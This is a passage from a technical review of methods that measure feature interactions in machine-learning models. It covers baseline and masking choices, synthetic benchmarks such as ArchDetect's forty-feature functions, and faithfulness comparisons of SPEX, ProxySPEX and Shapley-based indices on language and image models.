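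This measure favors the hypothesis. The only direct subset of a single feature is the empty set, so every single feature on the list counts as a complete success whenever the empty set is also on it. In the paper's example, the largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The rate is 7/8, even though the only pair is missing one of its two direct subsets, {3}. A stricter measure, which requires all subsets of a set to be on the list, was lower and fell as the list grew.

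The result is also weak evidence about Möbius coefficients. The "over the moon" model has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, yet its eight Fourier coefficients are all equally large, so its rate is 100%. One would expect high rates from a model with a few AND functions, whether or not smaller groups of words also interact.

ProxySPEX, however, relies on the Fourier hierarchy because it helps the trees. A tree grows one split at a time and chooses splits that reduce its error immediately. If a large interaction comes with smaller ones, the first splits improve the predictions and lead the tree towards the remaining features. With a pure parity function of five features, no single split helps, because the average output is the same whether any one feature is present or absent. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that boosted trees do poorly on a sum of ten such functions. SPEX doesn't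 need a hierarchy, so its extra runs can be worthwhile on models of this kind.

Both methods have trouble with AND functions of many features. If each feature is present with probability 1/2, all the features in a ten-feature AND are present in only one mask out of 1,024 on average. A set of 5,000 random masks would contain about five such masks, too few for a reliable estimate unless the effect is very large.

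In a test on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 features, about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the complete set extracted from the trees. The trees therefore have a compact description, but the original model may still have interactions that the trees didn't learn.

### Correcting the errors of the trees

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, also trains boosted trees on masked outputs. One difference from ProxySPEX is that it computes an index's scores directly from the leaves, using the exact method for trees described above. ProxySPEX's Fourier calculation can produce up to 4^d coefficients for a tree of depth d, or about a million at depth ten, but a tree of that depth has at most 1,024 leaves. ProxySHAP can therefore use deeper trees.

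Second, it can correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Because the indices are linear,

score in v = score in the trees + score in (v − the trees).

The first term is exact, and SHAP-IQ estimates the second from the outputs already collected. The variance of this estimate depends on the size of the function SHAP-IQ is applied to. If the trees' errors are a tenth as large as the original outputs, the variance falls by a factor of about 100. With the correction, the scores become exact once the sample includes every subset, which is not true of ProxySPEX.

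The correction doesn't always help, because the noise of SHAP-IQ's estimator grows with the number of features and with the order. In tests on 32 tabular data sets, it made pair scores more accurate in small and medium-sized problems but sometimes made scores for larger interactions less accurate. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). When they explained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement.

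Across 54 data sets, Thies and colleagues report lower errors for ProxySHAP than for ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that many of the models explained in the tabular tests were boosted trees, which may favor a tree-based method, though ProxySHAP also had lower errors on other kinds of model. They ran the models on every subset only for inputs of up to 25 features. For larger inputs, they needed models whose exact scores can be computed in other ways, such as tree ensembles, certain graph networks and constructed functions. The errors for language models on long texts are unknown because nobody can calculate the exact scores for hundreds of words.

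## Is there a true set of interactions to test the methods against?

Comparing an estimate with the exact value of an index shows whether the estimator works, but not whether the index describes how the model combines its features. To test that, researchers build functions whose interactions they know in advance and check whether a method finds them. But even a formula with two variables has no single correct interaction score, because the score depends on how the analyst removes features, which baseline they use, and which output they explain.

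### Removing correlated features

The function x₁ + x₂ contains no interaction under the statistical definition. Suppose both features have a mean of 0 and are always equal in the data, and we explain the output at (1, 1). The conditional value function fills in an absent feature from the present one, so it sets both to 1 when either is present. The outputs with neither, one and both features present are 0, 2 and 2, and the surplus is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. The interventional value function fills in the absent feature without using the present one, so the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the surplus is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

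*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes this choice using functional analysis of variance, which splits a function into a constant, a component for each feature, a component for each pair, and so on. The component for a set S is the average output over the features outside S, minus the components of all smaller sets inside S. The value of this component at a given input is the Möbius coefficient of S. The fixed-baseline, interventional and conditional value functions take this average over different values, so each gives a different decomposition.

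For two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the surpluses at (1, 1) are:

| Function | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −2ρ |
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1 + ρ | 1 − ρ |

At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gives −1.8 for the sum and 0.1 for the product. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the sum contains the stronger interaction.

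The interventional score of the product also depends on the correlation, because when both features are absent, this version replaces them with a pair of values from the same data point, and the product of such a pair averages ρ. If the analyst drew the two replacements separately, the average would be 0 and the surplus would be 1. All three columns agree when ρ is zero.

Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and included an irrelevant fourth feature, x₄, correlated with the others. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave all four features about the same individual effect. For the exact function, these effects are 6.5 for each of the first three features and 6.4 for x₄. The surplus of x₁ and x₄ is −6.1, although x₄ doesn't appear in the formula.

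### The scale of the output

Suppose that a classifier's raw score, or logit, is 0 at the baseline and that each of two features adds 2 to it. There is no interaction in the logit. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 with neither feature, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both, so the surplus is

0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28.

The second feature adds less than the first because the probability cannot exceed 1. If the baseline logit were −4 instead of 0, the same two features would raise the probability from 0.018 to 0.119 and then to 0.5, and the surplus would be +0.28. For small changes, the interaction is proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so it is positive when the probability p is below one half and negative when p is above it.

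Conversely, if each feature adds 0.2 to a probability of 0.5, the probabilities are additive, but the logits have a surplus of 0.50.

Researchers explain different outputs. Tsang and colleagues explain a classifier's logit. Muschalik and colleagues describe the shapiq package, which also includes value functions that measure a model's loss or the entropy of its prediction. These functions can introduce interactions that are absent from the model's output. Suppose x₁ + x₂ correctly predicts 2 at (1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The squared error is 4 with neither feature, 1 with either feature alone and 0 with both. The surplus of the error is therefore 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, even though the model is additive.

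Which of these outputs to explain depends on the purpose. The logit suits an analyst who wants to know how a classifier combines evidence, while a loan applicant may care about the probability. But if a method explains probabilities, a test should not penalize it for reporting interactions that are absent from the logit.

### The choice of baseline

For x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 2), the baseline (0, 0) gives a surplus of 4. With the baseline (1, 1), the four outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the surplus is 1. The general formula for this function is

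surplus = (x₁ − x₁′) · (x₂ − x₂′).

With the baseline (1, 1), the baseline output is 1, each feature adds 1 on its own, and their interaction adds 1, so the total is still 4.

A different baseline can also reverse the sign of the surplus or make it zero. With a baseline of (3, 1), the first feature falls from 3 to 2 while the second rises from 1 to 2, and the surplus is −1. With (2, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so the surplus is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the appropriate baseline generally depends on the data. A black image may be a reasonable baseline for photographs, but black may carry information in an X-ray or a document scan.

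Blank text isn't necessarily neutral either. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a sentiment model that rates reviews from −1 to 1. It rates "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81, but its baseline rating is already 0.54, which they interpret as a bias towards positive reviews. The scores for the words and their interactions therefore explain only the remaining 0.28. If the baseline were rated 0, they would explain the full 0.81.

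### Fidelity to the model or to the data

The argument for replacing features independently is that it shows what the model does with its inputs. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) summarizes a causal version of this argument by Janzing and colleagues. Removing a feature is an intervention, which should break the link between that feature and the others. By this reasoning, the conditional value function is wrong in principle, because it lets the remaining features carry information about the missing one. The fourth feature in the example above illustrates this concern.

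The argument against it is that the resulting inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the input (1, 0) never occurs, so training doesn't directly constrain the model's output for it. A sentence with one half blanked out is similarly unusual, and Jumelet and Zuidema warn that a model may behave erratically on such input. An interaction score could then reflect this erratic behavior rather than how the model handles real sentences.

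If two features are always equal and have mean 0 and variance 1, the functions x₁·x₂ and x₁² give the same output on every input that can occur, so no test on realistic inputs could show which one a network had learned. At (1, 1), the interventional version gives the pair a surplus of 2 in the first function and 0 in the second. The conditional version gives 0 in both, because it never evaluates the functions outside the data.

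Someone auditing a particular network will usually want the interventional version or a well-chosen baseline, because the network might one day receive unusual inputs. The conditional version makes more sense for using a model to study relationships in the data, but it requires a good estimate of the distribution of the missing features, and its negative scores often mean only that two features carry the same information.

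For text, a compromise is to have a language model fill the gaps, as Jin and colleagues do. Jumelet and Zuidema describe a version with BERT. A fixed baseline needs one model run per set of features, but this approach needs many, because each set is filled in many different ways. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 background samples for the interventional version in their experiments.

Even after an analyst has settled all of this, a pair's discrete derivative can depend on which other features are present. Fumagalli and colleagues call it the pure interaction when none are present and the full interaction when all are. The Shapley-based indices average it over different sets of other features. A known formula therefore determines which sets interact, but not how large each score should be.

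Muschalik and colleagues call the exact scores for their 2,042 benchmark configurations ground truth, but these scores can't show that Faith-Shap is a better description than Shapley-Taylor. This is true even for the synthetic benchmarks, which are sums of switches with known interactions.

### Forty features with planted interactions

Most tests on constructed functions check only whether a method ranks the interacting pairs above the others, not whether it estimates the sizes of the interactions correctly. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

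Tsang and colleagues, in *How does this interaction affect me?*, tested their detector, ArchDetect, on four functions of 40 features. Every feature equals 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. Each function contains the sum of all 40 features, which adds no interactions, and the following terms:

| Function | Planted interactions | Interacting pairs out of 780 |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | Products of features 1–10 with one another, and of each of 11–20 with each of 21–30 | 145 |
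| F₂ | AND of features 1–20, and AND of features 11–30 | 335 |
| F₃ | AND of features 1–20 at their baseline values, and AND of features 11–30 | 335 |
| F₄ | AND of features 1 and 2 with feature 3 at its baseline value, and AND of features 11–30 | 193 |

Each AND outputs 1 if all its conditions hold and −1 otherwise. The published AUC scores are:

| Function | ArchDetect | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Neural Interaction Detection | Two-way ANOVA |
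|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| F₂ | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F₃ | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F₄ | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Integrated Hessians also scored 1.0 on F₁. It could not run on the other three, since it needs derivatives.

The exact scores of the two Shapley-based indices separate the planted pairs from the rest, even though their test results on three of the four functions make them look almost useless. Tsang and colleagues explain the low results by saying that the competing methods were not designed to detect these interactions, but that can't be true of the indices themselves.

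The AND of 20 features is a constant plus twice a switch with 20 members. A pair in such a switch scores 1/19 under the Shapley interaction index, so a planted pair in F₂ should score 2/19, or about 0.105, if it belongs to one AND, and twice that if it belongs to both. Every other pair should score exactly zero. The same scores hold for F₃. Shapley-Taylor gives planted pairs in F₂ smaller scores, about 0.011 for a pair in one AND, but still above zero. Both indices therefore have an exact AUC of 1.0 on both functions.

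In F₄, the two pairs that combine feature 3 with feature 1 or 2 have negative scores, because feature 3 switches the effect off. Ranking pairs by the absolute value of their scores again gives an AUC of 1.0. Ranking them by signed score puts those two pairs last and lowers the AUC to 0.99, still far above 0.51.

### Why the indices scored near chance

The likely explanation is sampling error. An exact calculation by brute force would take 2⁴⁰ model outputs, or about 1.1 trillion. The appendix to the preprint of *How does this interaction affect me?* describes both indices as methods that rely on random contexts, but does not state how many contexts or random orders Tsang and colleagues used.

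The scores also changed between versions although the functions were the same, which would not have happened if the scores had been exact. In the June 2020 preprint, Shapley-Taylor's AUCs on the last three functions were 0.50, 0.53 and 0.51.

Dhamdhere and colleagues define a pair's Shapley-Taylor score using the features that arrive before both of its members in a random order. In an AND of 20 features, the discrete derivative is nonzero only if the other 18 have all arrived, so each order gives a nonzero score to only one pair, the last two to arrive. The other 189 pairs receive zero and tie with the pairs that don't interact. By this calculation, one order should find about two of the 335 planted pairs in F₂, which gives an AUC of 0.50.

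The AND of baseline values in F₃ is easier to find. Its discrete derivative is nonzero when none of the other members has arrived, which is true for every pair that includes the first member to arrive, so one order is enough to find 19 pairs. This explains why, of the last three functions, Shapley-Taylor did best on F₃.

| Source of the Shapley-Taylor scores | F₂ | F₃ | F₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with 1 random order | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
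| Preprint | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Expected with 20 random orders | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Published paper | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Exact scores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agreement is close, but it doesn't prove that Tsang and colleagues used these numbers of orders. The same explanation fits the Shapley interaction index. If each context includes every other feature with probability 1/2, all 18 others are present together in about one of every 262,144 contexts. With a modest sample, the index would detect only the three pairs among features 1, 2 and 3 in F₄, and the expected AUCs would be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, which match the published values.

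A similar problem probably affects ANOVA and Neural Interaction Detection, which learn from data. If each feature is 1 or −1 at random, all 20 features of an AND equal 1 in about one data point per million. A network trained on ordinary samples would have little chance to learn the interaction, so Neural Interaction Detection would be unlikely to find it.

ArchDetect does have an advantage on these functions. For 40 features, it needs 1,642 model runs, as many as Shapley-Taylor needs for two random orders. With two orders, Shapley-Taylor's expected AUCs would be only about 0.51, 0.56 and 0.51. To find 95% of the pairs in a single 20-feature AND, it would need about 570 orders, or roughly 470,000 runs. So the table is good evidence that random sampling is an inefficient way to find very large ANDs, but not that the indices assign the wrong scores.

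### A function that ArchDetect would miss

The four functions fit the two contexts that ArchDetect checks. An AND of input values responds when everything else is present, and an AND of baseline values when everything else is absent. F₄ mixes input and baseline values, but only among three features, so each pair leaves just one other feature to set. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the functions as suited to the contexts they care about.

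The result reverses if we make a small change and use an AND that requires features 1, 2 and 3 to be at their input values and features 4, 5 and 6 to be at their baseline values. For each of the 15 pairs of features, the discrete derivative is nonzero only when some of the other four features are present and others are absent. ArchDetect never tests such a context, so it would give all 15 pairs a strength of zero, as it does for the majority vote of five.

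The exact Shapley interaction index is 0.1 for two features on the same side and −0.067 for two features on opposite sides. Random sampling would find these pairs quickly, since one in 16 random contexts has the right combination. ArchDetect would score at chance on a benchmark made of such functions, and the sampled index would score near the top.

Tsang and colleagues' assumption about blank values excludes these cases. The assumption is plausible for many sentences but less so for a medical model, where a low reading on one test can matter only when readings on others are high. We can't use the benchmark to measure how often the assumption holds, because its functions satisfy it by design.

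### Learning the interactions from data

An older set of tests uses more varied formulas. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* presents ten functions of ten features, with products, exponentials, roots and trigonometric terms. One of them is

x₁x₂ + 2^(x₃ + x₅ + x₆) + 2^(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₇) + sin(x₇ · sin(x₈ + x₉)) + arccos(0.9x₁₀),

in which 12 of the 45 pairs interact. The scale matters here too, because 2^(x₃ + x₅ + x₆) by itself would become additive after taking its logarithm.

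The experiment drew 30,000 data points from each function and used a third of them for training. It counted a pair as interacting if it belonged to any larger interaction. The average AUCs over the ten functions were:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical lasso (a penalized linear model with pair terms) | 0.698 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.721 |
| RuleFit (a statistic based on average predictions) | 0.764 |
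| Additive Groves (tests based on constrained regression trees) | 0.87 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, either version | 0.92 |

One version of Neural Interaction Detection uses an ordinary feedforward network. The other adds a small separate network for each feature to model its individual effect. This makes the main network less likely to represent those effects itself and produce spurious interactions as a result.

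The two networks have equal averages but differ greatly on some functions. On the sixth, the ordinary network reached 0.98 and the other version only 0.70. According to the paper, this one function heavily influences the ordinary network's average. On the second, Additive Groves did best with 0.88, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for the two networks. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on which functions the test includes.

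The comparison also slightly favors Neural Interaction Detection, because its rule of using the smaller of two weights was chosen over five alternatives based on tests on the same ten functions. Testing on new functions would have been fairer, although the rule also has a theoretical motivation.

A more basic limitation is that these scores depend on both the network learning the interaction from the data and the detector finding it in the weights. If the network failed to learn x₁x₂, or learned a spurious interaction, a detector that reported this correctly would lose marks. The test suits discovering interactions in data, which was a main purpose of the method, but it is a weaker test of how well the method explains a trained model. It also doesn't test attribution, since a ranking can be perfect even if every score has the wrong sign or size.

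### Networks that have learned a known rule

Jumelet and Zuidema try to ensure that the network has learned the rules behind its data. They train small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones in artificial languages with known grammars, and continue until the networks classify every training and test string correctly. They argue that a network can reach this accuracy only by relying on the grammar, so a faithful method should give high scores to pairs of symbols that the grammar links.

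In the simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical. Another language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested brackets of two types. For each symbol of interest, Jumelet and Zuidema rank its interactions with all N symbols in the string from 0 (lowest) to N − 1 (highest), then divide the correct partner's rank by N − 1. The average result is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random scores.

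The experiments vary the attribution method and the way symbols are removed separately. The methods include Archipelago, the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians. The replacements for removed symbols include zero vectors, a fixed substitute for each symbol, samples from well-formed or corrupted strings, and symbols drawn with or without regard to the rest of the string.

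The identity language shows why the replacement matters so much. Suppose that a perfect model outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 for any other, and that the input begins with "aa". The baseline determines the scores of the first two symbols:

| Baseline begins with | Neither symbol from the input | First only | Second only | Both | Surplus | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
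| bc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline "bb" is also well-formed, so replacing both symbols leaves the output unchanged. A method that scores joint effects, such as ArchAttribute, therefore gives the pair zero, even though the surplus is largest here. The baseline "ab" already has the input's first symbol, so the surplus is zero, while the joint effect is 1. The model follows the same rule perfectly in all three rows, but either kind of score can miss the interaction if the baseline is unsuitable.

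Two networks with perfect accuracy could also receive different interaction scores. Perfect accuracy constrains a network only on well-formed strings and their corrupted versions. A string with some symbols replaced by zero vectors is neither, so the two networks could treat it differently. Using samples from the language as replacements avoids unfamiliar symbols but can still produce unusual combinations.

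Jumelet and Zuidema find that the methods vary greatly in how well they recover the grammar, and that some succeed only in specific configurations. They warn that success on these small languages may not predict success on natural language, which they call the attribution generalization problem. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) repeats this warning. If a method fails on a simple known rule despite a suitable baseline and enough samples, there is good reason to doubt it, but a method that passes still needs testing on the kind of model it is supposed to explain.

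## How do the methods compare on trained language and image models?

Nobody knows the correct interaction scores for a large trained network, so researchers judge a method's scores indirectly. Some compare the scores with human labels for phrases, sentences or parts of images. Others calculate the faithfulness R², which measures how well the scores predict the model's output on masked inputs. Still others remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

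These measures can give conflicting results. If a sentiment model ignores negation and rates "not bad" as negative, an explanation that gives the phrase a negative score correctly predicts the model's output but contradicts the human label.

### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues made an early comparison in *How does this interaction affect me?*, using one language model and one image model. The language model was BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentences whose phrases people had rated on a five-point scale. They tested each method by correlating its scores with those ratings.

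The image model was ResNet152, which classifies photographs. The labels came from MS COCO, a data set in which people have outlined and named the objects in each picture. A segment that belongs to the class the model predicted should score higher than one that doesn't, and the AUC measures how often it does.

| Method | BERT, single words (correlation) | BERT, phrases (correlation) | ResNet152, segments (AUC) |
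|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.670 | 0.794 | not applicable |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.622 | 0.742 | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| MAHE | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.712 |
| Occluding the whole group | 0.333 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.657 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | not applicable | 0.128 | not applicable |
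| Shapley interaction index | 0.160 | −0.018 | 0.530 |

ArchAttribute, which scores a group of features by its whole effect when the rest of the input is blank, ranks first in every column. Integrated Gradients scores single features, but summing its scores within each group works much better on phrases and images than using the indices designed for interactions.

This happens because the labels describe joint effects. A person who reads "bad, awful" rates the phrase as negative, which matches the sum of the single-feature scores (−1.0) in the earlier example but not the surplus (+0.6). The labels therefore test a quantity that a surplus is not meant to measure. Shapley-Taylor's results fit this explanation, since its correlation is 0.657 for single words but only 0.286 for phrases.

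Shapley-Taylor could have produced better phrase scores. At order three or higher, the scores of two words and of their pair are all Möbius coefficients, and their sum is exactly ArchAttribute's score for the pair. Tsang and colleagues instead use the pair's own score, which leaves out the two words' separate effects, as Shapley-Taylor's score for the phrase. Their comparison is good evidence against showing that number to a reader as a phrase's sentiment, but it doesn't show that the index describes BERT incorrectly.

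The rows also cover different sets of phrases. Methods that would take too long on larger groups ran only on pairs, and the table includes only the top and bottom 10% of each method's own scores. Tsang and colleagues report similar results at other percentiles.

The single-word column is inconsistent. Shapley-Taylor of order two or above gives a single word the same score as ArchAttribute, and Shapley-Taylor of order one gives it the same score as the Shapley interaction index. Its correlation should therefore equal one of theirs, 0.745 or 0.160, but it equals neither. Sampling error could explain the difference, as it probably does for these indices on the constructed functions.

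Even a perfect correlation with human labels would show only that an explanation is plausible. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) likewise notes that, for generated text, agreement with reference sentences does not confirm that those sentences influenced the output. If ResNet152 recognized boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful explanation would give the water a high score and so agree less with the human labels. Tsang and colleagues worry that users will distrust a working model, which is a reason to test for plausibility, but an auditor can't assume that the model works.

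In a case without labels, Tsang and colleagues applied their method to COVID-Net, a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The explanations of its positive predictions tended to highlight the great vessels near the heart. We can't determine from the explanations whether this is a medically useful sign or an accidental feature of the training images.

Kang and colleagues also used human labels to test SPEX, their method for finding large Fourier coefficients in long inputs. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, in which annotators have marked the sentences needed for each answer. They scored each method by taking its ten most important interactions, calculating the share of marked sentences in each, and averaging the ten shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of model runs they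 tried. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three marked sentences.

Three marked sentences form only seven non-empty sets, so ten distinct interactions must include at least one unmarked sentence. Even a perfect explanation would therefore score below 1. The measure also gives full credit to a marked sentence listed on its own, so a method can score well without finding how the sentences interact.

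### Predicting the output on masked inputs

The faithfulness R² compares the explanation's prediction v̂(S) with the model's output v(S) over all 2ⁿ masks:

R² = 1 − Σ over S of [v̂(S) − v(S)]² / Σ over S of [v(S) − v̄]²,

where v̄ is the average output. An exact explanation scores 1. Predicting the average output for every mask scores 0, and an explanation that does worse than this has a negative R².

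In "not bad", the Shapley values predict +0.5 for "not" alone and −0.1 for "bad" alone, while the true outputs are −0.2 and −0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.98 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.98/0.75 = −0.31. The best possible single-feature explanation reaches an R² of 0.35 with the same word scores. It changes only the constant, which is the prediction for the blank input, from 0 to −0.35. A negative R² can therefore result from the constant rather than from bad word scores. Shapley values can't adjust the constant because they must match the model's output for the blank input exactly.

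Kang and colleagues measured R² on three tasks. For sentiment, they explained DistilBERT's ratings of film reviews. For HotpotQA and DROP, they used the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured how likely it was to repeat its original answer when part of the text was missing. DROP's questions are about paragraphs and often require counting or arithmetic. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. They tested each explanation on 10,000 random masks per input. The numbers in brackets in the table are the highest order they could run.

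| Task and input length | SHAP | Banzhaf values | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 (3) | 0.98 (3) | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.82 (2) | 0.90 (2) | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | not run | not run | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 (2) | 0.53 (2) | 0.58 |
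| DROP, 512–1,023 words | −0.23 | 0.48 | not run | not run | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.73 (4) | 0.84 (4) | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.40 (3) | 0.72 (3) | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.32 (2) | 0.59 (2) | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | not run | not run | 0.63 |

Banzhaf values with a constant are the best linear fit when all masks count equally, so the Banzhaf column shows roughly the highest score any single-feature explanation can reach on this measure. On the shortest reviews, individual words explain 84% of the variance in DistilBERT's output. Adding pairs raises this to 96%, and adding triples to 99%. DistilBERT is therefore close to additive on short reviews, and pairs account for most of the remaining variance.

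The results on HotpotQA are very different. With 8 to 15 sentences, single-feature scores explain only 38%, while adding pairs raises this to 63%, triples to 77% and sets of four to 84%. We would expect this if a question needs two facts from different articles, since a sentence containing one fact is of little use when the other is masked.

Faith-Banzhaf has a higher R² than SPEX in three rows of the table, including the sentiment row for 16–31 words, although the paper claims in a figure caption that SPEX outperforms all baselines on that task. But SPEX can still run on longer inputs, where Faith-Banzhaf would need to list too many groups. On short inputs, the penalized regression on Fourier terms that Kang and colleagues suggest usually gives a higher R² than their implementations of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap.

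SPEX's improvement over Banzhaf values shows what interactions add. Its improvement over SHAP overstates this, because Banzhaf values also score single features and do far better than SHAP. LIME's results are close to those of the Banzhaf values in almost every row. On the longest reviews, R² is −17.31 for SHAP, 0.59 for Banzhaf values and 0.71 for SPEX.

R² has no lower limit, so one badly fitted input can dominate an average. Third-order Shapley-Taylor had an R² of −710.85 on reviews of 16–31 words, probably because of estimation error. A 31-word review has 4,495 triples, and a random mask keeps about 560 of them. Small errors in the scores of those triples can add up to a large error in the prediction.

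On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, Faith-Shap has an R² of −19.14 at order two. Estimation error seems a less likely cause, since the samples could cover most of the possible masks. Faith-Shap must fit the model's outputs on the blank and complete inputs exactly. If the output on a blank context is unusual, that requirement can distort the other predictions.

### Longer inputs and fewer model runs

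Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX, which finds interactions by training boosted trees on a model's outputs for masked inputs, on sentiment, DROP, HotpotQA and an image-captioning task with CLIP. Their single-feature baseline was LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small scores to zero. On average across the data sets, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. ProxySPEX also kept improving as they added masks after LASSO had stopped. This supports the explanation that LASSO did worse because it can't represent interactions, and not just because it had too little data.

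Butler and colleagues justify using LASSO instead of SHAP on the grounds that SHAP has a negative R² in Kang and colleagues' tests. It does in 11 of the 17 combinations of task and length. For inputs as long as those in the ProxySPEX experiments, SHAP scored −6.77 on sentiment, −5.29 on DROP and −0.31 on HotpotQA, so the choice was sensible. The indices that list every group were too slow to include, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement would have come from pairs alone.

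It is also unclear which language model Butler and colleagues explained. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both.

### Which methods R² favors

R² measures the same equally weighted squared error that Faith-Banzhaf minimizes, so no explanation of the same order can beat exact Faith-Banzhaf scores. We can see the advantage in the "over the moon" model:

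| Explanation | Order | R² over all eight masks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1 | −0.90 |
| Banzhaf values with a constant | 1 | 0.43 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 0.81 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 2 | 0.86 |

All these scores are exact, so they differ only because the indices are defined differently. The order-two indices have the same ranking in Kang and colleagues' results for short and medium-length reviews, so this ranking is weak evidence about how language models combine words. The size of the gap is more informative. On the shortest reviews, Faith-Banzhaf leads Faith-Shap by only 0.03 at order two, and the lead disappears at order four.

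The measure also suits SPEX and ProxySPEX. With equal weights, the squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared errors in the Fourier coefficients, so keeping the largest coefficients gives the highest R² for any fixed number of Fourier terms. In "not bad", the squared coefficients are 0.0625 for "not", 0.0025 for "bad" and 0.1225 for the pair. The pair therefore accounts for 65% of the variance, which a single-feature explanation misses.

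A high R² is easier to reach with more terms, so a fair comparison has to consider how many each explanation uses. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* cites a proof that AND-OR interactions can reproduce a language model's output on every masked input, but the complete set of Möbius coefficients also does this for any function. On the shortest reviews, SPEX reaches an R² of 1.00 with 370 coefficients on average, while the Banzhaf values reach 0.84 with at most 15 scores and a constant. On the longest reviews, SPEX reaches a higher R² with about 82 coefficients than the Banzhaf values do with more than 1,000.

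Weighting all masks equally also means that the test mostly uses inputs with about half their features removed. In a 100-word review, about 95% of random masks keep between 40 and 60 words. The test almost never includes a review with only one or two words missing, although users may care about such small changes. This puts SHAP at a disadvantage because it gives the most weight to nearly blank and nearly complete inputs.

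In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) make the weights adjustable. Their method, FIxLIP, keeps each feature with probability p and fits the best second-order polynomial to the resulting masks. With p = 0.5, it gives Faith-Banzhaf. They recommend a higher p when heavy masking makes inputs look unlike normal ones, leaving images unrecognizable and captions ambiguous.

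The choice of p, the probability that a mask keeps each feature, can change the sign of a single-feature score. Baniecki and colleagues convert a pair explanation into single-feature scores by adding p times each pair's score to the scores of both members. For "not bad", this gives −0.2 + 1.4p for "not" and −0.8 + 1.4p for "bad". At p = 0.5 the scores are 0.5 and −0.1, but at p = 0.9 they are 1.06 and 0.46. The score for "bad" becomes positive because "not" is present in 90% of the masks.

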